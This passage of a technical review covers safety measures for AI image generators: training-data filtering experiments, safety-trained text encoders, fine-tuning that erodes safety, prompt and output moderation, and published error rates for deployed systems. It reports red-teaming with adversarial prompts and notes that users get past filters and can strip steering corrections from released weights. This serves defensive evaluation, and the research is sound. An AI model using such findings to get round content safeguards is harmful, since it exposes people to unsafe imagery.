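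These limits can let through a lot of harmful content. A collection of one billion images could contain 40 million unacceptable ones and still have a pass rate of 96%. By LlavaGuard's count, LLaVA's data would have passed without any cleaning. The sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate the overall share of unacceptable items well, but if a type of harmful image made up 1 in 10,000 items, about two-thirds of such samples would contain none. The automated check is also easy to pass if the developer has already used the same classifier to remove everything it flags.

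The standard's definition of unacceptable content is much broader than LlavaGuard's, however. It lists 31 risks, 29 of which count as "illegal and unhealthy" in training data. They include pornography, violence and discrimination, but also inciting subversion of the state, harming the national image, infringing copyright and violating privacy. A political cartoon could violate none of LlavaGuard's nine categories and still be unacceptable under the standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated a draft companion standard on training data. Its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

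The standard is formally a recommendation, but Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, says such standards can become binding in practice when regulators refer to them, and this one is meant to support the official registration of AI services. CSET says in a note to its translation of the Standardization Administration of China's final text that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

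## What removing harmful images does to a model

Developers who filter training data often reason that a model cannot produce what it was never trained on. They conclude that removing harmful images from the data will make the model unable to produce them.

In experiments, an image generator trained on filtered data produces fewer unsafe images, but it still produces many when users ask for them, even if the filter was very strict.

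### The same model on different data

Friedrich and colleagues tested the argument by training the same image generator several times and changing only the data. The generator had 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained one version on their full collection of 7.94 million images, 1.2% of which LlavaGuard had flagged as unsafe, and another on only the images that LlavaGuard had passed. For two more versions, they duplicated unsafe images until these made up 5% of the data in one and 9.6% in the other.

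Each model then generated 10,000 images from 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, which were meant to draw out unsafe content in one of LlavaGuard's nine categories. Many of the adversarial prompts came from websites where people share AI images, so they partly reflect what real users request. LlavaGuard then classified the images.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Safe prompts only | Adversarial prompts only |
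|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% (unmodified) | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

The share of unsafe images in the training data made no measurable difference on safe prompts. On adversarial prompts, more unsafe training images led to more unsafe outputs, but the effect levelled off. Raising the share from zero to 1.2% added about 4 points to the overall rate of unsafe outputs, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. A developer with heavily contaminated data would therefore gain little from a filter that removed only half of the unsafe images, because most of the benefit comes from removing the last few.

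Three other classifiers also judged the outputs. Their estimates of how much of the filtered model's output was unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, but all three rated it safer than the model trained on unmodified data. This agreement matters because LlavaGuard had also selected the training images, and a classifier can miss the same kinds of unsafe content when it filters images and when it judges outputs.

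The team repeated the comparison with five training runs for each dataset and five sets of outputs from each run. On average, 17.7% of the filtered models' outputs were unsafe, compared with 21.8% for the unfiltered models. Results for the filtered models ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, all below the lowest unfiltered result, 20.6%. In the published table, the first row and first column for each dataset are identical, which looks like a copying mistake, so the exact spread is uncertain.

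### Share and number

Friedrich and colleagues found that the share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. When a model was trained on one million images, 1.2% of them unsafe (the same share as in the full collection), 21.5% of its outputs were unsafe. This was not significantly different from the 20.6% for a model trained on the full collection. The rate was 26.2% when the one million images included all 96,000 unsafe images from the full collection.

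All these models trained for the same number of steps, so those with a higher unsafe share also trained on unsafe images more often. To separate the two effects, the team trained another model on data with 0.6% unsafe images for twice as long. Its unsafe rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the unsafe share to 1.2% without the extra training added 1.6 points.

This suggests that a filter with a given recall helps about as much on eight million images as on one million. But this may not apply to very small datasets. With only 100,000 images, the unsafe rate was 23.5%, perhaps because the model had too little variety to learn from.

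### Two figures that need context

Friedrich and colleagues describe the increase from 1.2% unsafe training images to 20.6% unsafe outputs as a 17-fold amplification. This figure compares the share of unsafe images in a dataset with the results of a test in which 90% of the prompts were adversarial. On safe prompts, the same model produced 0.9% unsafe images, slightly less than the share in its training data. The filtered model, which was trained without any flagged images, still produced 16.6% unsafe images, so the unsafe training images account for only about 4 of the 20.6 percentage points.

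The team also estimates that filtering removes about 35% of the risk from adversarial prompts. The baseline for this estimate is the model trained on 5% unsafe images, a level the team created by duplication. Compared with the model trained on the unmodified data, filtering reduces the risk by about 20%, from 22.8% to 18.3%. A developer whose collection resembles the original should expect a reduction closer to 20%.

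The experiments were also small by commercial standards. A version with 3.6 billion parameters gave similar results, 16.3% with filtering and 19.7% without, but both sizes came from one model family, and no dataset had more than nine million images. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes a commercial generator with 32 billion parameters. The company filters its own training data, so it has an interest in how people judge filtering, and it employs Felix Friedrich and supplied computing power for the study. However, the results do little to promote filtering, and the team has made its models, images and labels available to other researchers.

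### Did the filter miss something?

Unsafe images that LlavaGuard missed probably explain only a small part of the 16.6%. When the three other classifiers checked the 7.85 million images it had passed, at least two of the three flagged the same image in only 1% of cases. Friedrich and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, which kept only images that all four classifiers classified as safe, but the rate fell only to 13.6%.

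Part of that three-point drop may be chance, since repeated runs with the original filter differed by more than three points. But some of it may be real, since in a comparison of two smaller datasets of equal size, the rate was 15.3% with LlavaGuard alone and 13.8% with all four classifiers. Either way, missed images seem to explain only a small part of the unsafe outputs.

The training images in these runs were all AI-generated, so the team also trained a model on 1.5 million real web images from MONET, which LlavaGuard had filtered in the same way. The rate of unsafe outputs rose to 23.1%, higher than in any run with filtered AI-generated images, so the remaining unsafe outputs are not specific to AI-generated training data. The team did not train a model on the unfiltered web images, so the experiment doesn't show how much the filter lowered the rate for real images.

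Most prompts that produced unsafe images did so only some of the time. When the team ran 256 of the test prompts 16 times each on the filtered model, 57% produced no unsafe images, 40% produced some, and 2% produced only unsafe images. A single refusal or harmless image is therefore weak evidence of what the next attempt will produce.

### Composition

The most likely explanation is composition, a model's ability to combine things it learned separately into something absent from its training data. An image generator can learn what a knife looks like from pictures of kitchens, fear from portraits of actors, and a red puddle from pictures of spilled paint. A violence filter should keep all of these pictures, but a model may be able to combine what it learned from them into a violent scene.

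Models can produce whole scenes that were missing from their training data, so it is hard to defend filtering on the grounds that a model cannot produce what it has never seen. The claim is more plausible for the parts of a scene, but a filter would then have to remove those parts, and most of them are harmless. The argument works best for harmful things that a model cannot easily assemble from harmless ones.

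In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small image generators from scratch on coloured shapes, leaving out some combinations of shape and colour to test whether the models could still produce them. With about 15,000 training pictures, accuracy on the missing combinations was around 40% when each shape had appeared in two colours on average, and 100% when it had appeared in six or more. Adding more pictures of combinations already in the training data did not consistently improve accuracy.

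When a combination of shape and number of objects was missing from the training data, the models drew the right shape only 10% of the time, even after seeing three-quarters of all possible combinations. The models were also poor at going beyond the range of their training data. After learning from circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw slightly larger ones but failed at 27 pixels and above.

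Photographs are far more complicated than coloured shapes, so these results are only a rough guide. They suggest that varied data, which developers want for quality, also helps a model assemble scenes that the filter removed. They also suggest that a filtered model should have the most trouble with content that includes something it never saw in any form.

In experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, the categories of unsafe output fit this pattern fairly well. Nudity and sexual content increased most consistently with the unsafe share of the training data, while hate and self-harm showed no clear trend. A model needs examples of naked bodies to draw one accurately, but it can produce a humiliating picture by arranging ordinary people and objects. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images, yet unsafe outputs in that category rose by only 0.8 points between the cleanest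 and the most contaminated model, compared with 2.4 points for nudity. The number of images a filter removes from a category is therefore a poor guide to how much it reduces unsafe output in that category.

Filtering can work much better if developers remove every image of a subject, including the harmless ones. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed all the images that a vision-language model had assigned to 11 categories, including weapons, copyrighted characters and children. Given direct requests for these things, a generator trained on the complete data produced them 29.06% of the time, compared with 0.11% for one trained on the remaining images. In a separate experiment on ImageNet, they removed 869 of its 1,000 classes. Even when prompts described a removed object without naming it, a model trained on the filtered data produced it only 2.8% of the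 time.

The two teams used different prompts and judges, so their percentages are not directly comparable. They also removed different kinds of images. LlavaGuard's policy allows photographs of legally held guns, from which a model can learn what guns look like. Sundara Rajan and colleagues removed such photographs too, along with 38% of their dataset.

The evidence that composition causes the remaining unsafe outputs is indirect. Friedrich and colleagues reached this explanation by ruling out others and did not trace any unsafe picture back to parts of safe ones. Some of the outputs may also be false alarms. LlavaGuard flagged only about 1% of pictures from safe prompts, but it could easily make more mistakes on the borderline pictures that adversarial prompts tend to produce. Still, Black Forest Labs gives composition as a reason for filtering nudity from its own data, since a model could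 combine lawful features into an unlawful image.

### Safety-trained text encoders

A developer can also change how the generator interprets prompts. Friedrich and colleagues trained their generator with three text encoders, including Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP that researchers had trained further to weaken its unsafe associations.

| Text encoder | Unsafe outputs, unmodified data | Unsafe outputs, filtered data |
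|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (the default) | 20.6% | 16.6% |
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| Safe-CLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

With filtered data, Safe-CLIP produced 42% fewer unsafe outputs than the default encoder and about 35% fewer than ordinary CLIP, which is the fairer comparison because Safe-CLIP is built from it. Switching from CLIP to Safe-CLIP also reduced unsafe outputs more than filtering the data did, as the model with Safe-CLIP and unmodified data was safer than the model with CLIP and filtered data.

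Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, explain how Safe-CLIP works. Its training examples come in sets of four: a safe image, its caption, and an unsafe version of each. Training moves the numbers for the unsafe items towards those that the original CLIP assigns to the safe ones. For captions, one part of the training objective is

loss = − average of cos(T(unsafe caption), T₀(safe caption))

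Here T is the encoder being trained and T₀ is a frozen copy of the original. The cosine similarity, cos, is highest when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so lowering the loss brings the unsafe caption closer to the safe one. Other parts of the objective do the same across images and captions and keep safe items near their original positions. When given an unsafe prompt, an image generator that uses the encoder receives numbers that resemble those for a harmless scene, and it draws something closer to that scene rather than refusing.

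Yousaf and colleagues report that Safe-CLIP is about 22% less accurate than CLIP at classifying images into categories for which it had no specific training. They attribute part of this loss to poorly matched safe and unsafe examples. For instance, a caption about a gun on a table next to a child is paired with a safe caption about a cake next to some fruit. Their own method pairs each unsafe caption with the most similar safe one in the dataset, which in this case describes a child sitting at a table with food. This recovers up to 8% of accuracy.

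Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, found that Safe-CLIP's training wrongly treats every generated caption and image as unsafe. A caption about fraud, for example, may lead to a picture of an ordinary office. In the team's new dataset of 195,000 such sets, the generated caption, the image or both were safe in 47.7% of cases. ShieldCLIP labels captions and images separately and moves only the unsafe ones. The team reports fewer harmful outputs than with earlier safety-trained encoders.

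The lower classification accuracy does not seem to carry over to image generation. In tests by Friedrich and colleagues, pictures made with Safe-CLIP and ordinary CLIP scored almost the same for quality, though both scored lower on a measure of human preference than pictures made with the default encoder.

Even with Safe-CLIP, nearly one output in ten was unsafe. The team tested whether the default encoder carried a simple "unsafe" signal by calculating the average difference between its embeddings of unsafe and safe prompts and removing that difference during generation. The unsafe rate was 16.8% with the change and 15.6% without it, a difference within the margin of error. The encoder could still carry unsafe meaning in a more complicated way, so this test alone does not show that the rest of the model is responsible.

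### Fine-tuning on safe images

Fine-tuning can undo much of the benefit of filtering. After Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered model on attractive, safe pictures, its unsafe rate rose by 8.7 points, which put it above the unfiltered model's rate of 20.6% before fine-tuning. The other models' rates rose by 4.0 to 9.6 points.

The original fine-tuning was unusually long and showed the model each picture about 1,600 times. But a run one-twentieth as long raised the rate by the same amount, so excessive repetition is probably not the cause. The model with Safe-CLIP also became less safe, going from 9.2% to 18.6%, but it remained safer than the default model after the same treatment.

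The team suggested that fine-tuning simply made the model more capable, which fits a trend across 17 open image generators released between 2022 and early 2026. Newer models were generally more capable, and the share of unsafe outputs on the same prompts rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Differences in developers' safety policies could also explain some of that increase.

Fine-tuning can improve safety if that is its purpose. Black Forest Labs reports that several rounds of targeted fine-tuning reduced successful attempts to produce sexual abuse imagery by 77% to 98%, based on tests by an outside company. It did not measure how well this protection lasts when users fine-tune the models themselves. A safety test of a model before fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about the version people eventually use.

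### What filtering costs in quality

Critics of filtering argue that models also learn useful things from harmful images. A photograph of a firearm, for example, shows how light falls on metal and how a hand grips an object. Whether losing these images matters seems to depend on how many the filter removes.

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss from filtering. The filtered model scored 28.1 on FID, which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from real photographs, and the unfiltered model scored 27.9 (lower is better). Scores for how well the pictures matched their prompts were also almost identical. But the filter had removed only 1.2% of the images, and the test prompts described everyday scenes, so the test might have missed a problem with unusual poses, for example.

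Sundara Rajan and colleagues, who removed 38% of their data, did find a loss. Their model's score on DPG-Bench, which tests how well generators follow detailed prompts, fell from 84.2 to 79.3, even though they excluded prompts about the removed subjects. In their ImageNet experiment, they asked for dogs made of materials such as bronze. These materials were common in the removed images but rare in pictures of dogs. The model trained on all the data reproduced the requested dogs and materials better than the one trained on filtered data, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.69.

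The two results are compatible, since one team removed about thirty times as large a share of its data as the other. Neither result shows what happens when the share is in between, such as the 19% of pairs that CommonPool's toxicity filter discarded.

Sundara Rajan and colleagues propose keeping the unwanted images but confining what the model learns from them. They split the caption of an unwanted image in two. For a picture of a dark rifle on sand, one part names the rifle and the other mentions only a dark object on sand. A separate set of weights is trained on each part. Before using the model, the developer removes the set trained on the part naming the rifle. This version scored 82.3 on DPG-Bench and produced the unwanted subjects in 1.63% of direct requests. On ImageNet, putting the removed weights back restored the unwanted subjects, so a developer who publishes such a model would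 have to keep those weights private.

The best-known complaints about quality concern how Stable Diffusion draws human bodies. Fortune (2022) reported that Stability AI filtered adult content for version 2.0 to keep sexual content apart from images of children. Version 2.1, with its looser filter, drew bodies better, but Stability AI also credited more data and more training, so the original filter may explain only part of the problem. The company said that the looser filter had fewer false positives, which suggests that most of the missing images were harmless, so this episode doesn't show that a generator needs nude images to learn anatomy.

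The evidence about Stable Diffusion 3 is weaker. Users of its Medium version found that it often produced distorted bodies, particularly of people lying on grass. According to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, some users blamed the filtering of adult content. The Decoder reported problems with poses and words that were rare in the training data. A filter could have made certain poses rare, but they may already have been rare. The users' explanation remains a guess without a comparison between filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model.

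### The case for keeping harmful data

Some models need to recognise harmful images. An assistant that receives a photograph of a self-inflicted wound should recognise what it shows, and LlavaGuard could not have learned to detect unsafe images without examples of them. A model with a clear concept of harmful content may also be easier to steer away from it.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on language models with one billion parameters. All the models learned from the same cleaned web text, plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. As the share of 4chan text rose, the models became better at recognising toxic text but, without further measures, also wrote more of it.

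The team then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Steering finds a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the activity away from it as the model writes. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a test with prompts about groups such as ethnic minorities.

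| Method | Clean training data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model that had seen toxic text ended up much less toxic than the clean one with steering and DPO, but the difference was small with supervised fine-tuning. Weak steering barely affected the model's ability to predict ordinary text, but strong steering harmed it, and more so in the model trained on 4chan. The benefits of toxic data shrank when it made up much more than 10% of the total.

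Li and colleagues think this happens because a model has to represent more concepts than it can keep separate. If a concept rarely appears in the training data, its representation may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing one also disturbs the others. In a very small artificial model, the overlap decreased as examples of the rare concept became more common.

This is one experiment on small text models, and its main benefit depends on someone applying the correction. If a developer publishes the weights of a steered model, users can run it without the steering, and it will then be more toxic than a model trained on clean data. DPO changes the weights themselves, so users would at least download the correction with the model.

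For image generators, however, the closest evidence favors removing unwanted images before training over making the model forget them afterwards. Sundara Rajan and colleagues trained a generator on all of ImageNet and used existing methods to make it forget 869 unwanted classes. After the best of these methods, 7% of requests for an unwanted class still succeeded, compared with 2% for a model trained without those classes. The treated model also followed prompts about the remaining classes less closely. But forgetting 869 classes is an extreme task, and the team did not test whether training on more or fewer unwanted images would have made it easier.

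Developers have more reason to keep harmful images in the training data of an assistant or guard model, which must recognise harm, than in that of an image generator. They can train a separate detector on harmful images and use it to filter the generator's data. This separation is harder with a single model that both reads and creates images, because learning to recognise a harmful scene may also help it draw one.

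## Checking prompts and generated images

An image generator trained on filtered data can still produce unsafe images, so companies that host one usually check both the prompts and the generated images. They can intervene before generation, during it, once the image is finished, or later by acting against the user's account, and they have different information at each stage.

### Before generation

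A prompt filter checks the user's words and any picture the user uploads. The words can reveal a purpose that isn't visible in the finished picture. For example, someone might ask for a fake news photograph of a politician taking a bribe, and the result might look like two people shaking hands. Stopping the request before generation also saves the computation needed to make the picture.

The disadvantage of checking prompts is that the filter has to predict what the generator will draw. It can also make mistakes if it judges the text and the uploaded picture separately. OpenAI analyses the two together in ChatGPT Images 2.5 to catch malicious edits. Checking both together matters for sexualised edits of real people, because the original portrait may be ordinary.

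### During generation

Safe Latent Diffusion, a 2023 method, changes the image as it forms. It works with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. At every step, the model normally estimates the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once without any text. The difference between the two estimates shows how the prompt changes the image, and the model amplifies that difference.

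Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third estimate, using a text that lists unwanted subjects such as violence and nudity. In simplified form,

guided estimate = N + s × [(P − N) − w × (U − N)]

Here N is the estimate without text, P the estimate with the user's prompt and U the estimate with the unwanted subjects. The number s sets how strongly the model follows the prompt, and w sets how strongly it moves away from the unwanted subjects. The method sets w to zero in the parts of the picture that are not heading towards those subjects and makes no changes in the earliest steps, so the overall composition tends to stay the same. A user who asks for something borderline gets a milder picture instead of a refusal.

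This kind of steering doesn't require a yes-or-no verdict, but it only works on subjects that are on the list and that the model has learned. It also requires access to the model's calculations, so a company cannot add it to a generator it rents from someone else.

A system can also change the request before generating an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode in which the model first reasons about the request and has learned to turn harmful requests into safe ones. On prompts designed to produce forbidden images, 6.7% of the images made in thinking mode broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode.

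### After generation

An output filter examines the picture itself, so it can catch unsafe content that the user didn't ask for. But it may lack information about the picture's purpose. Video needs more checks than still images because a threat may be only in the sound. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a system that scanned video frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scene.

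OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 show how much the prompt check and the image check each add to the other. An automated grader judged each picture ten times and decided by consensus whether it broke the policy. OpenAI then measured how many of the violating pictures each check would have stopped.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 | 464 |
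| Share caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating pictures missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, the image check caught 129 violating images that the prompt check missed, and the prompt check caught 60 that the image check missed.

The checks had lower recall in thinking mode, probably because the model had already made the most obvious requests safe and left the harder cases. The final result was still nearly the same: unsafe pictures that got past both checks made up 0.9% of all pictures in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. A filter's recall is therefore a poor measure of a whole system's safety unless one also knows how many unsafe pictures reach the filter.

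The real number of missed pictures is higher if the grader overlooks the same kinds of content as the filters.

### Action against accounts

Determined users still get past deployed filters, as Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos reported in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (October 2026). Companies therefore also look at what an account does over time, to find patterns that a filter judging each request separately cannot detect. For example, a request for a picture of a school entrance is little cause for concern by itself, but may be a serious concern if it appears among fifty requests about weapons.

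For Sora 2, OpenAI combined reports from users, automated detection and human review. It could remove videos or penalise users, who received a notice and could respond. It also used account information to apply stricter thresholds to people who might be under 18, so it could block a video for them that it allowed for other users.

Account-level action usually comes after the user has received at least some of the pictures. It is also hard for outsiders to evaluate. OpenAI's cards for Sora 2 and Images 2.5 don't include figures for how many accounts it suspended or how often those suspensions were mistaken.

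### Guard models and fixed categories

Many prompt and output filters are classifiers that score each category they were trained on, such as nudity or violence. If a company decides to forbid tobacco advertisements, someone must collect labelled examples and retrain the classifier before it can score that category.

A guard model such as LlavaGuard avoids this because it takes the policy as input along with each picture. One component converts the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model processes these together with the words of the policy to produce a verdict.

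In *SAFEVISION*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe training a guard model of this kind. The model can return a category alone, which is faster, or a category with an explanation. They found that training on one question and answer per picture made a model worse at understanding pictures and following policies, so they wrote six different question-and-answer pairs for each picture. They also made each category name a single unit of text instead of several, which reduced the time per verdict by about 18% and slightly improved accuracy.

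A model that can read a policy may still apply it poorly. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, tested this on UnsafeBench, a set of about 10,000 labelled images covering 11 policies. They gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, the definitions of all 11 policies and asked it to find any violation. Its F1 was 0.58 overall and below 0.3 on spam and health misinformation.

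The team then gave GPT-4o a precedent, which is an earlier decision about a similar image and the reasons for it. This raised its F1 to 0.73 overall, 0.66 on spam and 0.74 on health. The team had only 16 labelled images per policy for building the precedents. A short definition of spam leaves many cases unclear, and a worked example seems to resolve some of them.

For sexual content, adding a precedent didn't improve GPT-4o's F1, which was 0.79 with the definitions alone and 0.77 with a precedent. Stable Diffusion's much smaller fixed-category filter also reached 0.79. A company that only wants to block nudity may therefore gain little from a guard model, though a company with a long or changing policy has more reason to use one.

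### Error rates in deployed generators

OpenAI tested the complete system around Images 2.5, again with prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures. Users would have received an unsafe picture for 1.09% of the prompts with the larger of its two models and 1.41% with the smaller. The rate for Images 2.0 on the same prompts was 1.64%, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

The averages hide large differences between categories. The table shows results for the larger model.

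| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

The system relied almost entirely on blocking to stop sexual content, but mostly produced something harmless when asked for hateful content. Wrongdoing, which includes non-violent crimes, had the highest rate of unsafe pictures even though the system rarely needed to block anything. Even if every blocked request would have led to an unsafe picture, the checks missed more than a fifth of the unsafe pictures in this category, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 for sexual content. Wrongdoing may be harder to catch because a drawing that helps someone commit fraud can look like any other diagram.

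Few people send such prompts, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. But people make 4 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's tools, so even small rates matter. If 1 request in 1,000 resembled the test prompts, a rate of 1.09% would mean about 44,000 unsafe pictures a week.

OpenAI runs these tests on its own products. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) is an outside evaluation that also covers two image generators. According to its companion website, *A Safety Report*, Google's Nano Banana Pro gave a safe result in 52% of cases on the T2ISafety benchmark, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 in 40%. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content.

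The evaluation also found that Nano Banana Pro tended to alter requests so that the pictures were milder, while Seedream mostly blocked them. When Seedream's filters missed a request, it often produced a highly toxic picture.

The prompts, policies and judges were all different, so the gap between these results and OpenAI's 99% doesn't show that OpenAI's system is much safer. Comparing companies would require running the same prompts through every system and having the same people label the pictures.

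### Three moderation services on the same images

Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared moderation tools in this way. Eight people labelled 1,500 AI-generated images for sexual content, violence, self-harm, hate and harmful stereotypes, with at least four judgements per image. The team then ran OpenAI's Moderation API, Amazon Rekognition and ShieldGemma on the same images. The Moderation API is a service for outside developers and differs from the safety model that checks pictures in ChatGPT.

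All three used a threshold of 0.5. Each cell of the table gives precision, recall and AUC, in that order.

| Category | OpenAI | Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98.2%, 30.4%, 0.92 | 64.7%, 70.7%, 0.83 | 10.0%, 20.1%, 0.50 |
| Violence | 93.4%, 68.6%, 0.94 | 93.7%, 63.4%, 0.81 | 59.3%, 37.2%, 0.79 |
| Self-harm | 93.3%, 14.9%, 0.95 | 17.5%, 64.9%, 0.71 | 9.4%, 58.5%, 0.68 |
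| Hate | 3.5%, 4.3%, 0.49 | 100%, 6.8%, 0.53 | 22.4%, 56.0%, 0.64 |
| Stereotypes | 5.2%, 8.2%, 0.47 | 0%, 0%, 0.49 | 9.9%, 31.7%, 0.46 |

OpenAI's percentages for sexual content imply that its service flagged about 57 images, of which 56 were sexual, while the labellers considered roughly 184 images sexual. The labellers counted even mild content as unsafe, which could make the service look worse than it is. But only about 56 of the 184 images were mild, so even if all the service's correct flags were for the roughly 128 more serious images, it missed more than half of those.

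Low recall can come from scores that don't separate harmful images from others, or from a threshold that is set too high. OpenAI's service caught only 14.9% of self-harm images, but its AUC was 0.95, which means its scores usually ranked those images above others. The threshold was too high to flag most of them, and a developer can fix much of this by lowering it.

The fix would lower precision somewhat. The service's precision on self-harm, averaged over all levels of recall, was about 0.66 in this collection, where about 6% of images showed self-harm. Such images are much rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of its flags would be wrong.

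All three systems ranked images with stereotypes no higher than other images, with AUCs between 0.46 and 0.49. No threshold would fix this, because a lower one would catch more stereotypes only by flagging more images overall. About 12% of the images contained a stereotype, so flagging images at random would have given a precision of about 12%. OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma both had slightly lower precision than that.

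The main reason is probably that OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma have no category for stereotypes or hate in images. The team therefore used the highest score from any of their categories, and a system built to find nudity and blood will rank a bloody picture above a demeaning caricature. The results for these two systems reflect the missing category more than a failed attempt to detect stereotypes or hate.

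A guard model's policy could include such a category, but that might not be enough. Hate was among the hardest categories in the tests by Yang and colleagues, where the best method had an F1 of only 0.61. The model would also miss any bias that shows only across many pictures.

### How well people agree

Some of a filter's apparent errors may come from the labels. Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured agreement among their labellers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was about 0.85 for sexual content and violence and 0.80 for self-harm, but only 0.62 for stereotypes and 0.61 for hate. One disputed picture showed a rally with British flags, which some people might see as hostile to minorities and others as ordinary patriotism.

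The eight labellers often disagreed, so no filter could match all of them. But they still agreed far more than they would have by chance, so unclear labels can't explain why the three systems did no better than guessing on stereotypes. All eight had a Greek cultural background, and a more varied group might have agreed less.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared three checkers with the judgement of two people on 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's safety checker agreed with the two people on 59.0% of the images, a classifier from the earlier study *Unsafe Diffusion* on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%.

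The last figure can be consistent with the same service's 30.4% recall on sexual content because agreement also counts harmless images that a checker correctly passes. In the study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, the service matched the labellers' verdicts on sexual content for roughly 91% of images, but a checker that passed every image would have matched them for 88%.

Researchers often use one checker to judge the results of another. Leng and colleagues ran images from Bagel, an open image generator, through an openly available filter for explicit images, then used the Moderation API to check those that got through. On one set of prompts, the share of unsafe images fell from 47.3% to 26.7%. The filter helped, but the true remaining share could be higher if the API missed some unsafe images.

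A checker can also make a weak generator look safe. For a sample of 50 unsafe prompts, 80% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were garbled, showing random patches or stray text. The API rated 99.4% of the garbled pictures from all the models in this test as safe. Those ratings were probably correct, but the generator's low unsafe rate partly reflects its failure to interpret the prompts. If a later version interpreted them better, the output filter would have more unsafe pictures to catch.

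### Photographs and generated images

Distribution shift is a difference between the material a classifier was trained on and the material it checks. Many image classifiers were trained on photographs, while an output filter checks only generated images. These can have unusual lighting or textures, impossible anatomy and scenes that nobody would photograph. Words in them may be misspelled or distorted, so a classifier that recognises a slur on a real poster may miss it on a generated one. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that this shift contributed to the poor results in their study, but they did not test the same systems on photographs.

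UnsafeBench can be used to test whether a classifier works equally well on photographs and generated images, because it contains both, labelled under the same 11 policies. A developer can compare the classifier's recall and false positive rate on the two sets. A large gap would suggest distribution shift, but only if the sets are about equally difficult. A classifier might do worse on the generated images because they include more borderline cases.

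The problem may be smaller for some guard models. Xu and colleagues trained SafeVision mainly on web images. The model was 92.0% accurate on other web images and 91.3% accurate on a separate test in which 77% of the images were AI-generated. The two tests used different categories, so the comparison is only indirect evidence, but it doesn't suggest a severe drop in accuracy.

Generators also change faster than most classifiers. Leng and colleagues describe earlier research in which detectors trained on pictures from older versions of Stable Diffusion did worse on pictures from newer ones until the researchers trained them further. Those detectors checked whether a picture was AI-generated rather than judging its content, but a developer would still be wise to retest an output filter whenever the generator changes.

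### Blocking legitimate requests

Every filter also blocks some acceptable requests. It may block a nurse who needs a diagram of a wound, or a teacher who needs a picture of a historical battle. These errors can affect some groups more than others, for example people who write in certain dialects.

OpenAI published both kinds of error for Sora 2, using thousands of prompts from specialist testers.

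| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Acceptable videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

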